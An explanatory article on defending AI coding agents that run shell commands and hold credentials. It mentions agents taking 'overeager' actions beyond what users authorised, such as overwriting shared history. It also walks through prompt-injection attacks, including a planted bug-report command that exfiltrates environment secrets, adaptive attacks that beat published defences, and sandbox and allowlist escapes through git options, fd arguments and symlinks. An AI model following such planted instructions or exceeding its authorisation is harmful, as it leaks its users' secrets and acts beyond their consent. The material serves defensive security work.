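# Securing AI agents that run shell commands and use credentials: design principles and how they hold up under attack

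## What are these agents, and how can they be attacked?

An AI agent is a large language model in a loop with ordinary software. The model outputs requests for actions as text, and the software carries them out and returns the results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read source files, run tests, edit code and send changes to a shared repository. They do much of this through a shell, the program that accepts typed commands. Developers run these agents on their own machines and in build systems, the servers that compile and test code automatically.

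Those machines also hold credentials, the secrets that prove authority to a service, such as passwords, API keys, access tokens and SSH keys. Agents read a lot of text that strangers wrote, including web pages, documentation and bug reports. Anyone who can put text in front of an agent may be able to steer it, and a misled agent acts with its owner's access. Some defences try to stop the model from following the attacker's text. System-level defences are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow it, and use rules outside the model to limit what the agent can then do.

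### How an agent runs a command

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, adopt a one-line definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." A tool is a function that the software around the model can run, and engineers call that software the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's product:

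1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with their arguments, a description of the working environment and the user's request.
2. The model generates either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to run one function. A call to the shell tool gives the command and can add a working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's example the command is `cat README.md`, which prints a file.
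3. The harness starts the command as a process on the computer and collects what it prints.
4. The harness appends the tool call and its output to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call. A single request from the user can lead to hundreds of calls.

The model can only propose a tool call, which other software has to execute (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026, *From model to agent*). System-level defences depend on this separation. Ordinary software can refuse or alter a call before it runs, the operating system can restrict the process while it runs, and the harness can filter the output before the model reads it.

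The loop also helps attackers because each new prompt contains the whole of the previous one. A hostile sentence in the output of the third command is still in the prompt when the model writes the fortieth, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space.

### What the command can reach

Without further restrictions, an agent's commands run with the rights of the account that started it. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The product includes a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can reach, but it is off by default, according to Anthropic's guide. Even with the sandbox on, the default settings let commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files.

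Build systems are similar. In GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, all components share one trust domain by default, according to *Under the hood* (GitHub, 2026). Keys and tokens are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the virtual machine can see.

| Within reach of the process | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|
| Files | Source code, configuration files that contain passwords, cloud credential files; also start-up scripts, which an attacker can alter so that hostile code runs again later |
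| Environment variables (named values that a program inherits from the program that started it) | A common place for API keys and access tokens; one short command prints them all |
| SSH keys | Logging in to servers, or changing code repositories, as the user |
| Logged-in command-line programs | Tools for GitHub or a cloud provider act for the user without asking for a password, so the attacker need not copy any secret |
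| Process information and logs | On Linux, the `/proc` directory exposes details of running programs; build logs sometimes contain secrets |
| The network | Sending data out, fetching more code, contacting internal services |

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection is text that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In direct prompt injection, the text arrives in the user's own message. In indirect prompt injection, it arrives in something the agent fetches, such as a web page or an email, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. Indirect injection is the main danger for agents with tools. Attackers have already used prompt injection to get into private GitHub repositories, as Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*.

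Databases once had a problem that looks the same. A website would build a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, for example `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '` followed by the input and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who typed `' OR '1'='1` got every row instead of the rows for one name, because the database treated part of the input as SQL, the language of the query. Parameterised queries fixed this. The programmer writes `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?`, and the database fixes the structure of that statement before binding the visitor's input to the question mark, so the input can only be a value, whatever characters it contains.

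A language model has no equivalent of the question mark in a parameterised query. Developers can put tags around untrusted text, and model providers give each message a role, such as system or user, to indicate how much weight it should have. But tags, roles and content all enter the model as one sequence of tokens (fragments of text, not the access tokens used as credentials), and the model predicts the next token from all of them. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that training a model to prioritise instructions, or highlighting which parts of its input are data, imposes a distinction on a technology that does not inherently have one. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection, and he advises against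 using language models where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to SQL's formal grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar. They also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) reliably got models to separate instructions from data well enough to be usable. These methods can still make attacks fail more often, but they don't guarantee that any given attack will fail.

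Coding work adds another difficulty because legitimate bug reports contain instructions, such as to install a particular version, run a script, or look at the last line. A user who asks for a fix wants the agent to follow them. Even if a model could identify the author of every sentence, it would still have to determine which of a stranger's requests serve the task.

### An attack through a bug report

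For example, a maintainer of an open-source project might ask an agent to fix a bug reported in a public issue, an entry in the project's online list of problems. The agent has a shell and a checkout, a local copy of the code. Its environment variables contain two secrets: a repository token that lets it push changes and post comments, and an API key that the harness uses to call the language model. The issue describes a plausible crash, but further down an attacker has planted instructions to run a certain command, supposedly to help with diagnosis, and post the full output in a reply. The command prints the environment variables, so the reply would expose both secrets.

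The agent fetches the issue, and the harness appends the text to the prompt. If the model mistakes the planted lines for part of its task, it writes a tool call for the "diagnostic" command. The harness runs the command and adds the output, which contains both secrets, to the prompt. The model's next call posts that output as a comment, where anyone, including the attacker, can read it. No program malfunctions, and each step uses access that the maintainer granted.

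The planted instructions could instead have told the agent to send the secrets to the attacker's server, or to leave the secrets alone and hide a back door in the bug fix, which would use the repository token for its intended purpose. GitHub designed its agent service with similar attacks in mind. Its engineers assume that a prompt-injected agent with a shell can search files, SSH keys, `/proc` and logs for secrets, then upload them or encode them in issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to the code).

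People often disagree about whether a defence works because they assume different attackers. The research literature usually assumes, as Narisetty and colleagues spell out, that the attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, may know the whole design including the defence, and can revise the attack against it. The attacker does not control the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or the enforcement layer (the code and operating-system mechanisms that check or restrict actions). The system prompt and the user's request are treated as trusted, and everything else, including files, web pages, tool results and stored memories, as untrusted. The weakness of this division is that a user may unknowingly paste in hostile text, which is then trusted as part of the user's request.

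For the bug-fixing agent, this describes someone who can write the issue, study the harness's published code, and open further issues if the first one fails. It leaves out the stronger adversaries in the survey by Kim and colleagues, such as those who plant a back door in the model or write directly to the agent's memory. The survey also lists outside attackers whose material contains no instructions. For example, a malicious software package can do damage when the agent unknowingly installs it. Limiting what the process can reach would help against such a package, but improving how the model handles instructions would not.

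### Four ideas from older computer security

Most system-level defences for agents apply principles that are about fifty years old, several of which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Least privilege means giving a component only the access its present task needs. A bug-fixing agent needs the checkout and some way to propose a change, but not the maintainer's SSH keys. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. Their list, summarised in the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, also says that a design should not depend on secrecy, which matters when an attacker knows the defence. A shell makes least privilege and complete mediation hard to apply, because it gives the agent all of the user's access and checking the text of a command controls very little of what the command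 does. For example, approving `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, does not control which files the test scripts open.

A reference monitor is a check that every access must pass through. Anderson (1972) introduced the idea in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, and set three requirements: the system always invokes the check, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough to verify. In an operating system, the kernel, the core program that controls the hardware, acts as the reference monitor for other programs. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user, tools as system calls and the harness as the kernel. They examined four general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and three similar systems, and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input.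 No privilege barrier therefore protects the check from an attacker who subverts that code. A second language model used as a judge also makes a poor reference monitor, because nobody can verify it and it may read the attacker's text itself.

Biba's integrity model addresses improper modification, whereas much of computer security addresses leaks. It ranks programs and data by how far they deserve trust. A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and a program may not write to anything above its current level. If these rules were applied strictly, the bug-fixing agent would drop to the stranger's level when it read the issue and could no longer push to the main branch in the maintainer's name. David C repeats a similar rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose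 information it is processing. But the agent has to read the issue and then change code, so practical designs need an approved way to restore its level, such as a trusted person endorsing the result, or they must keep the untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses the actions.

Ambient authority is power that a process has because of where it runs. When an agent runs `git push`, the command succeeds because the environment contains a usable credential, and nothing in the request shows on whose behalf the agent is acting. A capability, by contrast, is an unforgeable token that names one object and carries the rights to it, so a program can use only what it has been given. Ambient authority makes possible a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party induces to misuse its privileges.

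In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave a minimal agent five tools, including a shell, and ran it ten times in each of four scenarios without defences. The agent was built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded. It followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs, and it reached secrets in environment variables in all ten runs of the ambient authority scenario. Forty runs of one small agent cannot establish a failure rate for commercial products, but they illustrate that a hostile command, once running, can access secrets in the agent's environment.

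### How AgentDojo measures attacks and defences

Many of the published results on defences come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated applications, each with two sets of tasks. A user task is something a legitimate user wants, such as a count of the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code to the attacker's address. Every pairing of a user task with an injection task in the same application is one security case.

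| Application | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each case, the attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have written it and where the agent will see it while doing the user's task, such as in the body of an email. After the run, ordinary code inspects the state of the simulated application to check whether the agent sent the email or moved the money. A language model could judge the outcome with less preparation, but an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

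The attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, so a rate of 1% is about six cases. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when no attack is present. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects, so an agent that answers the question but also leaks the code gets no credit for that case.

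Neither measure means much alone. An agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Incompetence also lowers the rate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, probably in part because weaker models failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. At that time, every model solved fewer than 66% of the user tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases.

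Comparing AgentDojo scores from different years requires some care because the benchmark has grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations of user and injection tasks. The choice of attack matters at least as much. Researchers can add new attacks to AgentDojo, and its designers sometimes count a case as lost if any of several attacks succeeds, which represents a persistent attacker better than a single fixed text does. Many evaluations have still used fixed texts, and attackers who adapt to the defence have since broken several defences that had looked strong.

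AgentDojo is also a limited test for the bug-fixing agent, because none of its four original applications contains a shell, and a defence can do very well on it without ever handling shell commands. Most of AgentDojo's tools do one narrow thing, such as sending an email or making a payment, so a rule can identify the action from the tool's name and arguments. A shell tool, however, takes an arbitrary string that can start any program on the machine.

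## Can the model, a filter or a human approver be relied on to stop an attack?

In the bug-report attack, the leak would not have happened if the model had ignored the planted lines, a filter had flagged the issue before the model read it, or the maintainer had refused to approve the "diagnostic" command. None of these defences changes what the agent can reach, so their value depends on how often each judgement is correct when an attacker is trying to cause a mistake.

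### Twelve published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or against automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Their method is a loop: propose some attack texts, try them on the defended system, score the results, and use the scores to write better texts. They ran it in four ways:

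- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would push its output towards the attacker's goal. The researchers still consider these unreliable against language models.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model writes the texts, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well.
- In search, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful texts, in the manner of a genetic algorithm.
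- In human red-teaming, people play the attacker. More than 500 took part in an online competition.

| Defence | Method | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective text to the prompt | 98% |
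| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a test model can still repeat a secret key when given the text | Every case tested |
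| MELON | Runs the model again on a dummy task and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. RPO and Circuit Breakers also address a different problem, jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker. The contrast with fixed attacks is clearest on AgentDojo, where the benchmark's own attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and in 2% against MetaSecAlign.

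Many of the successful attack texts look like ordinary office procedure. One that got past Protect AI's detector described deleting a file as the company's new way of logging calendar changes. Nothing in it is suspicious out of context, and a filter strict enough to block it would also block a lot of legitimate text. Filtering is even harder for a coding agent, because genuine bug reports are full of requests to run commands. The attack on MELON exploited its dummy task, which is to summarise the tool results. The attacker added a line telling any system summarising the file to disregard the instructions in it, so the malicious tool call appeared only in the real run.

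On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search method succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Most projects won't face a crowd of 500 at once, but an attacker needs only one text that works. The automated attack on the filters also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a stranger posting bug reports usually wouldn't see. But attackers can practise on their own copy of any publicly available filter.

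### Newer models and a stronger attacker

Models have become much harder to fool since then. Gray Swan, a security firm, runs a public competition in which people write prompt injections. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind researchers wanted to know whether prompt injection was now solved or whether untried attacks would still work.

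The test uses 100 synthetic scenarios. Each gives the agent tools from two unrelated fields, such as tutoring and health tracking, and a user task that needs only one of them. The attacker's text is in the last tool result, and the attack succeeds if the model calls a particular tool from the other field with the right arguments, for example to record a certain blood pressure. Most of these goals are harmless by design, so a model cannot do well just by recognising harm. The test specifically measures whether the model follows instructions that arrive in a tool result.

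The attacker is a swarm of sixteen AI agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a suggested strategy. The agents post notes on shared boards, look up the best texts found so far and test up to 20 candidates each, which makes at most 320 tries per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's strongest model in the study, was also the strongest attacker:

| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 tries | After up to 320 tries |
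|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Resistance depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios for 150 tries. A resistance score therefore depends on the attacker used in the test, and because better attackers will presumably follow, it may fall without any change to the model. The swarm also did better when it could reuse what had worked. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm with no stored strategies to start from, Gemini 3.8 Flash still resisted in 35% of scenarios after 150 tries, but only in 5% when the swarm could save each success for use in later scenarios.

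These numbers do not predict how often credentials would leak. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs around its Gemini models, and a model that will record a stranger's blood pressure might still refuse to send out a password. In a smaller test, they turned those defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, which have openly malicious goals. A version of the swarm run by GLM-5.3 and limited to 25 tries succeeded in six. However, an attack can also consist of steps that are each routine, as when ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

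### How a low success rate grows with repeated attempts

An attacker who can open one bug report can usually open more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, p would have to be about 0.01%.

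Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rival models' rates were as high as 92%.

| Attempts | Reported | Every case has a 4.7% chance per attempt | 63% of cases have a 7.5% chance per attempt, the rest none |
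|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The gap between 63% and 99% shows that attempts are not equal and independent. Some combinations of task and attack are much easier than others. Any such variation pulls the average below the formula, because extra attempts add little when a case has already been broken or is very hard to break. The last column illustrates this with two invented groups of cases. It matches the first and last reported figures and comes within a percentage point of the middle one. Other explanations would also fit. For instance, attackers may keep trying similar texts, so one failure makes the next more likely.

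The risk is high even on the lower curve. In the illustration, an attack on a vulnerable case succeeds after about 13 attempts on average and almost certainly within a hundred. The other 37% of cases withstood these attacks but might not withstand different ones, and a maintainer cannot tell in advance which group the project belongs to. Failed attempts leave traces, such as a run of odd bug reports, and a maintainer who notices them can switch the agent off.

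Developers publish such tests in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. For an agent that operates a graphical interface, the rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, according to VentureBeat. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The coding figure is therefore not a reliable guide for a coding agent that also opens web pages in a browser.

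Claude Opus 5, released in mid-2026, had attack success rates of 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Those figures come from a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced a Gray Swan benchmark on which Claude models scored almost perfectly, so the 2.0% is probably not comparable with the 63% for Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, that result would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%.

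### Which model is answering?

Trained resistance is specific to each model, and users do not always know which model their agent is running. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that the security firm Adversa AI published in October 2026. The firm tested GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent, in its autopilot mode, which carries out steps without asking. The researchers had the agent read a web page that contained scrambled instructions and the means to unscramble them, and the agent decoded and followed the instructions. Within 28 seconds the attacker's server had the contents of `.env.prod`, a file in which many projects keep production passwords and keys. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

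The scrambling defeats filters that scan a page when it arrives, because the instructions are unreadable until the agent unscrambles them. The outcome also depended on the model, with one carrying out the attack in half of the attempts and two others refusing it. When Copilot's model selection is set to "Auto", the user neither chooses the model nor sees which one is running. A team that tested the attack on one of the models that refused it would learn little about its risk in a session with the vulnerable one.

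GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, saying that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. That is defensible in a narrow sense, since the agent used only access it already had, but coding agents routinely read strangers' web pages and bug reports. Heaton concludes that GitHub's position leaves customers responsible for what the agent reads and what it can access while reading it.

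### Asking a person

Most coding agents can ask the user for approval before running a command. But when people get many requests and nearly all are harmless, they stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

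A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own machines, but they would have to refuse dangerous commands several times as often for approval to be a dependable barrier.

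Many developers have also turned off permission prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them all. Almost half of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands, and most of those rules covered interpreters such as Python, which can run any code. Even a user who reads every prompt can judge a command only by its text.

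One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Most of the remaining prompts would be about something outside the sandbox, but users might still approve them without reading them.

### Asking another model

Another remedy is to let software answer. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. It sorts actions into three tiers:

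1. Tools that only read, and actions that match a narrow rule written by the user, run without a check.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, on the reasoning that the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the tool results, which might contain the attacker's text. In the bug-report attack, the classifier would receive a request to fix a bug and then a command that posts environment variables in public, and it could block the command without seeing the bug report. This is an advantage over a filter that has to read the hostile text, but it is lost if the user pastes hostile text into a message. Separately,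 a probe scans tool results and adds a warning for the agent when something looks like an injection.

The check has two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
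|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. An action is "overeager" if the agent goes beyond what the user authorised with no attacker involved. The 17% represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise overwriting the shared history.

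In Anthropic's later tests, the classifier did better than the average user, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

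Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. The effect of automatic approval is easier to see in OpenAI's Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the product's automatic review. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were not adapted to any of the systems tested.

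Auto mode did much worse in an independent stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests about running software and servers, missing 81% of the actions it should have blocked, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This was partly because many of the risky changes were file edits that, under the second tier, never reached the classifier. An error rate measured on obvious thefts evidently does not carry over to cases where the user's wishes are unclear. Anthropic itself describes auto mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends running it in an isolated environment.

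### The case for using them anyway

These defences are worth having because most attackers do not use a swarm of sixteen agents with 320 tries. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tested, but still consider filters useful, if limited, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards around it. Automatic approval also catches the agent's own mistakes.

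Adding layers of the same kind helps less than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. But an adaptive attacker looks for text that passes both, and Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of filters as well as single ones. It is better to combine a filter with a classifier that never receives the attacker's text, because wording that fools the filter can't directly affect the classifier.

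All of these defences reduce how often attacks succeed, but not the harm each successful attack does. If a filter and an approval classifier stopped 99% of attacks on the bug-fixing agent, the remaining 1% would still expose both the repository token and the API key. An attacker who posted the same issue to a thousand projects with similar agents could expect to steal both secrets from about ten of them.

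## How should tools be designed so that the agent has only the access it needs?

The planted "diagnostic" command worked because the agent had a shell, which can run any command. Developers can instead give the agent narrow tools, each of which performs one kind of action and takes a few typed arguments. Then, even if an attacker tricks the model, it can request only the actions those tools perform.

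### Which tools does the bug fix need?

The maintainer's agent has to read one issue, find and change some code, test the change and propose it. Five kinds of tool cover that:

| Step | Tool and arguments | Limits in the tool's own code |
|---|---|---|
| Read the report | `read_issue(number)` | Fetches issues from this project only |
| Find the fault | `search_code(text)`, `read_file(path)` | Reads only files inside the checkout |
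| Change the code | `edit_file(path, old_text, new_text)` | Cannot touch the configuration of Git or the build system |
| Test the change | `run_tests(test_name)` | Starts one fixed program, with no secrets in its environment |
| Hand over the result | `propose_change(title, description)` | Opens a pull request on a new branch and cannot merge it |

None of these tools can print environment variables or post a comment on an issue, so the planted instructions fail even if the model tries to follow them. An attacker can still try to make the agent include a back door in the bug fix, because the agent needs to be able to change code.

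Reading and writing belong in separate tools, so that the harness can grant one without the other. Some tools that appear only to read can also send data out. Lee, Kim and colleagues, who studied eight widely used coding agents in *Takedown* (2025), point out that a tool for fetching web pages can leak secrets, because the requested address can contain stolen text. The tool can send that text to an attacker's server unless the harness restricts which addresses it can request.

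Limiting the number of calls helps when a single call does little harm. The bug fix needs one pull request, so the harness can refuse a second. Suppose the agent may also fetch any of ten approved pages, and the attacker can see which page it requests. Each choice reveals about 3.3 bits, so leaking a 128-bit key would take 39 calls. A cap of five calls per session would limit the leak to about 17 bits per session.

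### How a narrow tool can turn out to be wide

Many narrow tools are wrappers around command-line programs. If a `run_tests` tool joins the model's argument to a command string and passes the result to a shell, a semicolon in the argument ends the intended command and starts another. This is the same mistake as in SQL injection, and the remedy is similar. The wrapper can start the program directly and pass the arguments as a list, so that the semicolon is treated as part of the test's name.

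A list does not determine how the program interprets each argument, though. Most command-line programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option. Antigravity, Google's development environment for agents, had a file-search tool that passed the model's search pattern to a program called `fd`. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that an attacker could put options in the pattern and use the file search to run arbitrary code. The attack also bypassed Secure Mode, Antigravity's most restrictive setting, which should confine all commands to a sandbox. A wrapper can prevent this by rejecting patterns that begin with a hyphen, or by inserting `--` before the pattern, which many programs recognise as the end of the options. A search function from a programming library avoids the problem because it has no command line.

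File paths need similar care because a path can start with `src/` and then climb out of the checkout through a series of `..` steps. A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can have a harmless name inside the project but lead to the user's SSH keys. Git repositories can contain symbolic links, so a stranger can supply one. The tool should therefore resolve the path to its real location, check that location, and open the file it checked. If it looks up the name again to open the file, an attacker may have replaced the link since the check.

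All but one of the agents that Lee and colleagues examined mishandled links that led out of the project. The security firm Wiz found a related flaw, GhostApproval, that bypassed user approval in six major coding assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*). When a tool checks only the name of a link, a user can approve a change to one file while the program changes another.

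The harness also has to check that the model is allowed to use the tool it requests. One agent in Lee and colleagues' study had a read-only mode, but it would still write a file if injected text got the model to request it. Anthropic's API at the time did not check requested tools against the list the agent had supplied, whereas the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did. A harness that left this check to the model provider could therefore run tools the user had never enabled.

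### Why approving commands by name fails

Many coding agents keep the shell and use an allowlist of commands they may run without approval. In OpenAI's Codex, commands on the allowlist also ran outside the sandbox. The list included `git show`, which normally displays a saved change.

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) describes how an attacker could use `git show` to run code. One option sends the command's output to a file, and another controls what the output contains. Injected instructions could lead the agent to use both options to overwrite the project's Git configuration, which can name an external program for displaying differences between files. The next time anyone ran `git diff`, Git would start the attacker's program with the user's full rights. The attack relies on Git working as designed and on the mistaken assumption that a command that usually reads can never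 write.

Fogel's firm, Pillar Security, reported the flaw on 7 January 2026. Reviewers at Bugcrowd, which handled the report, could not reproduce it at first because the model refused the injected instruction. OpenAI released a fix on 4 February. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and any settings they override, and it asks for approval unless the command only reads. Fogel warns that a developer who wants to block Git's dangerous options would have to audit each of its many options. Taking Git off the list would be simpler but would add approval prompts, which many users accept without reading.

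Checking a command's arguments is not enough, because configuration files can change what the command does. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws through which the Git configuration in a received repository could run commands in seven coding agents. Four were still unpatched when the article appeared in September. Checking the program's name is not enough either, because the computer has to search for a program with that name and can find the wrong one. The security firm Cymulate found flaws in five agent products, including one class that made tools run a program the attacker had placed in the project folder.

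Vendors disagree about who is responsible for preventing attacks by malicious repositories. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, Amazon promptly patched Kiro, its coding environment, in response to a report of such an attack, while OpenAI closed a report about Codex as "Not Applicable".

To apply an allowlist at all, the agent must divide a line of text into commands exactly as the shell will. Lee and colleagues found several ways in which agents got this wrong:

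- One agent did not notice that a line break starts a new command.
- Another overlooked command substitution, in which the shell first runs a command embedded in the arguments of another.
- A third searched for an approved command anywhere in the line, so it was enough to mention one in a comment.

Two agents asked the user whenever a command contained special characters. This is safer but interrupts more often, because developers use those characters all the time.

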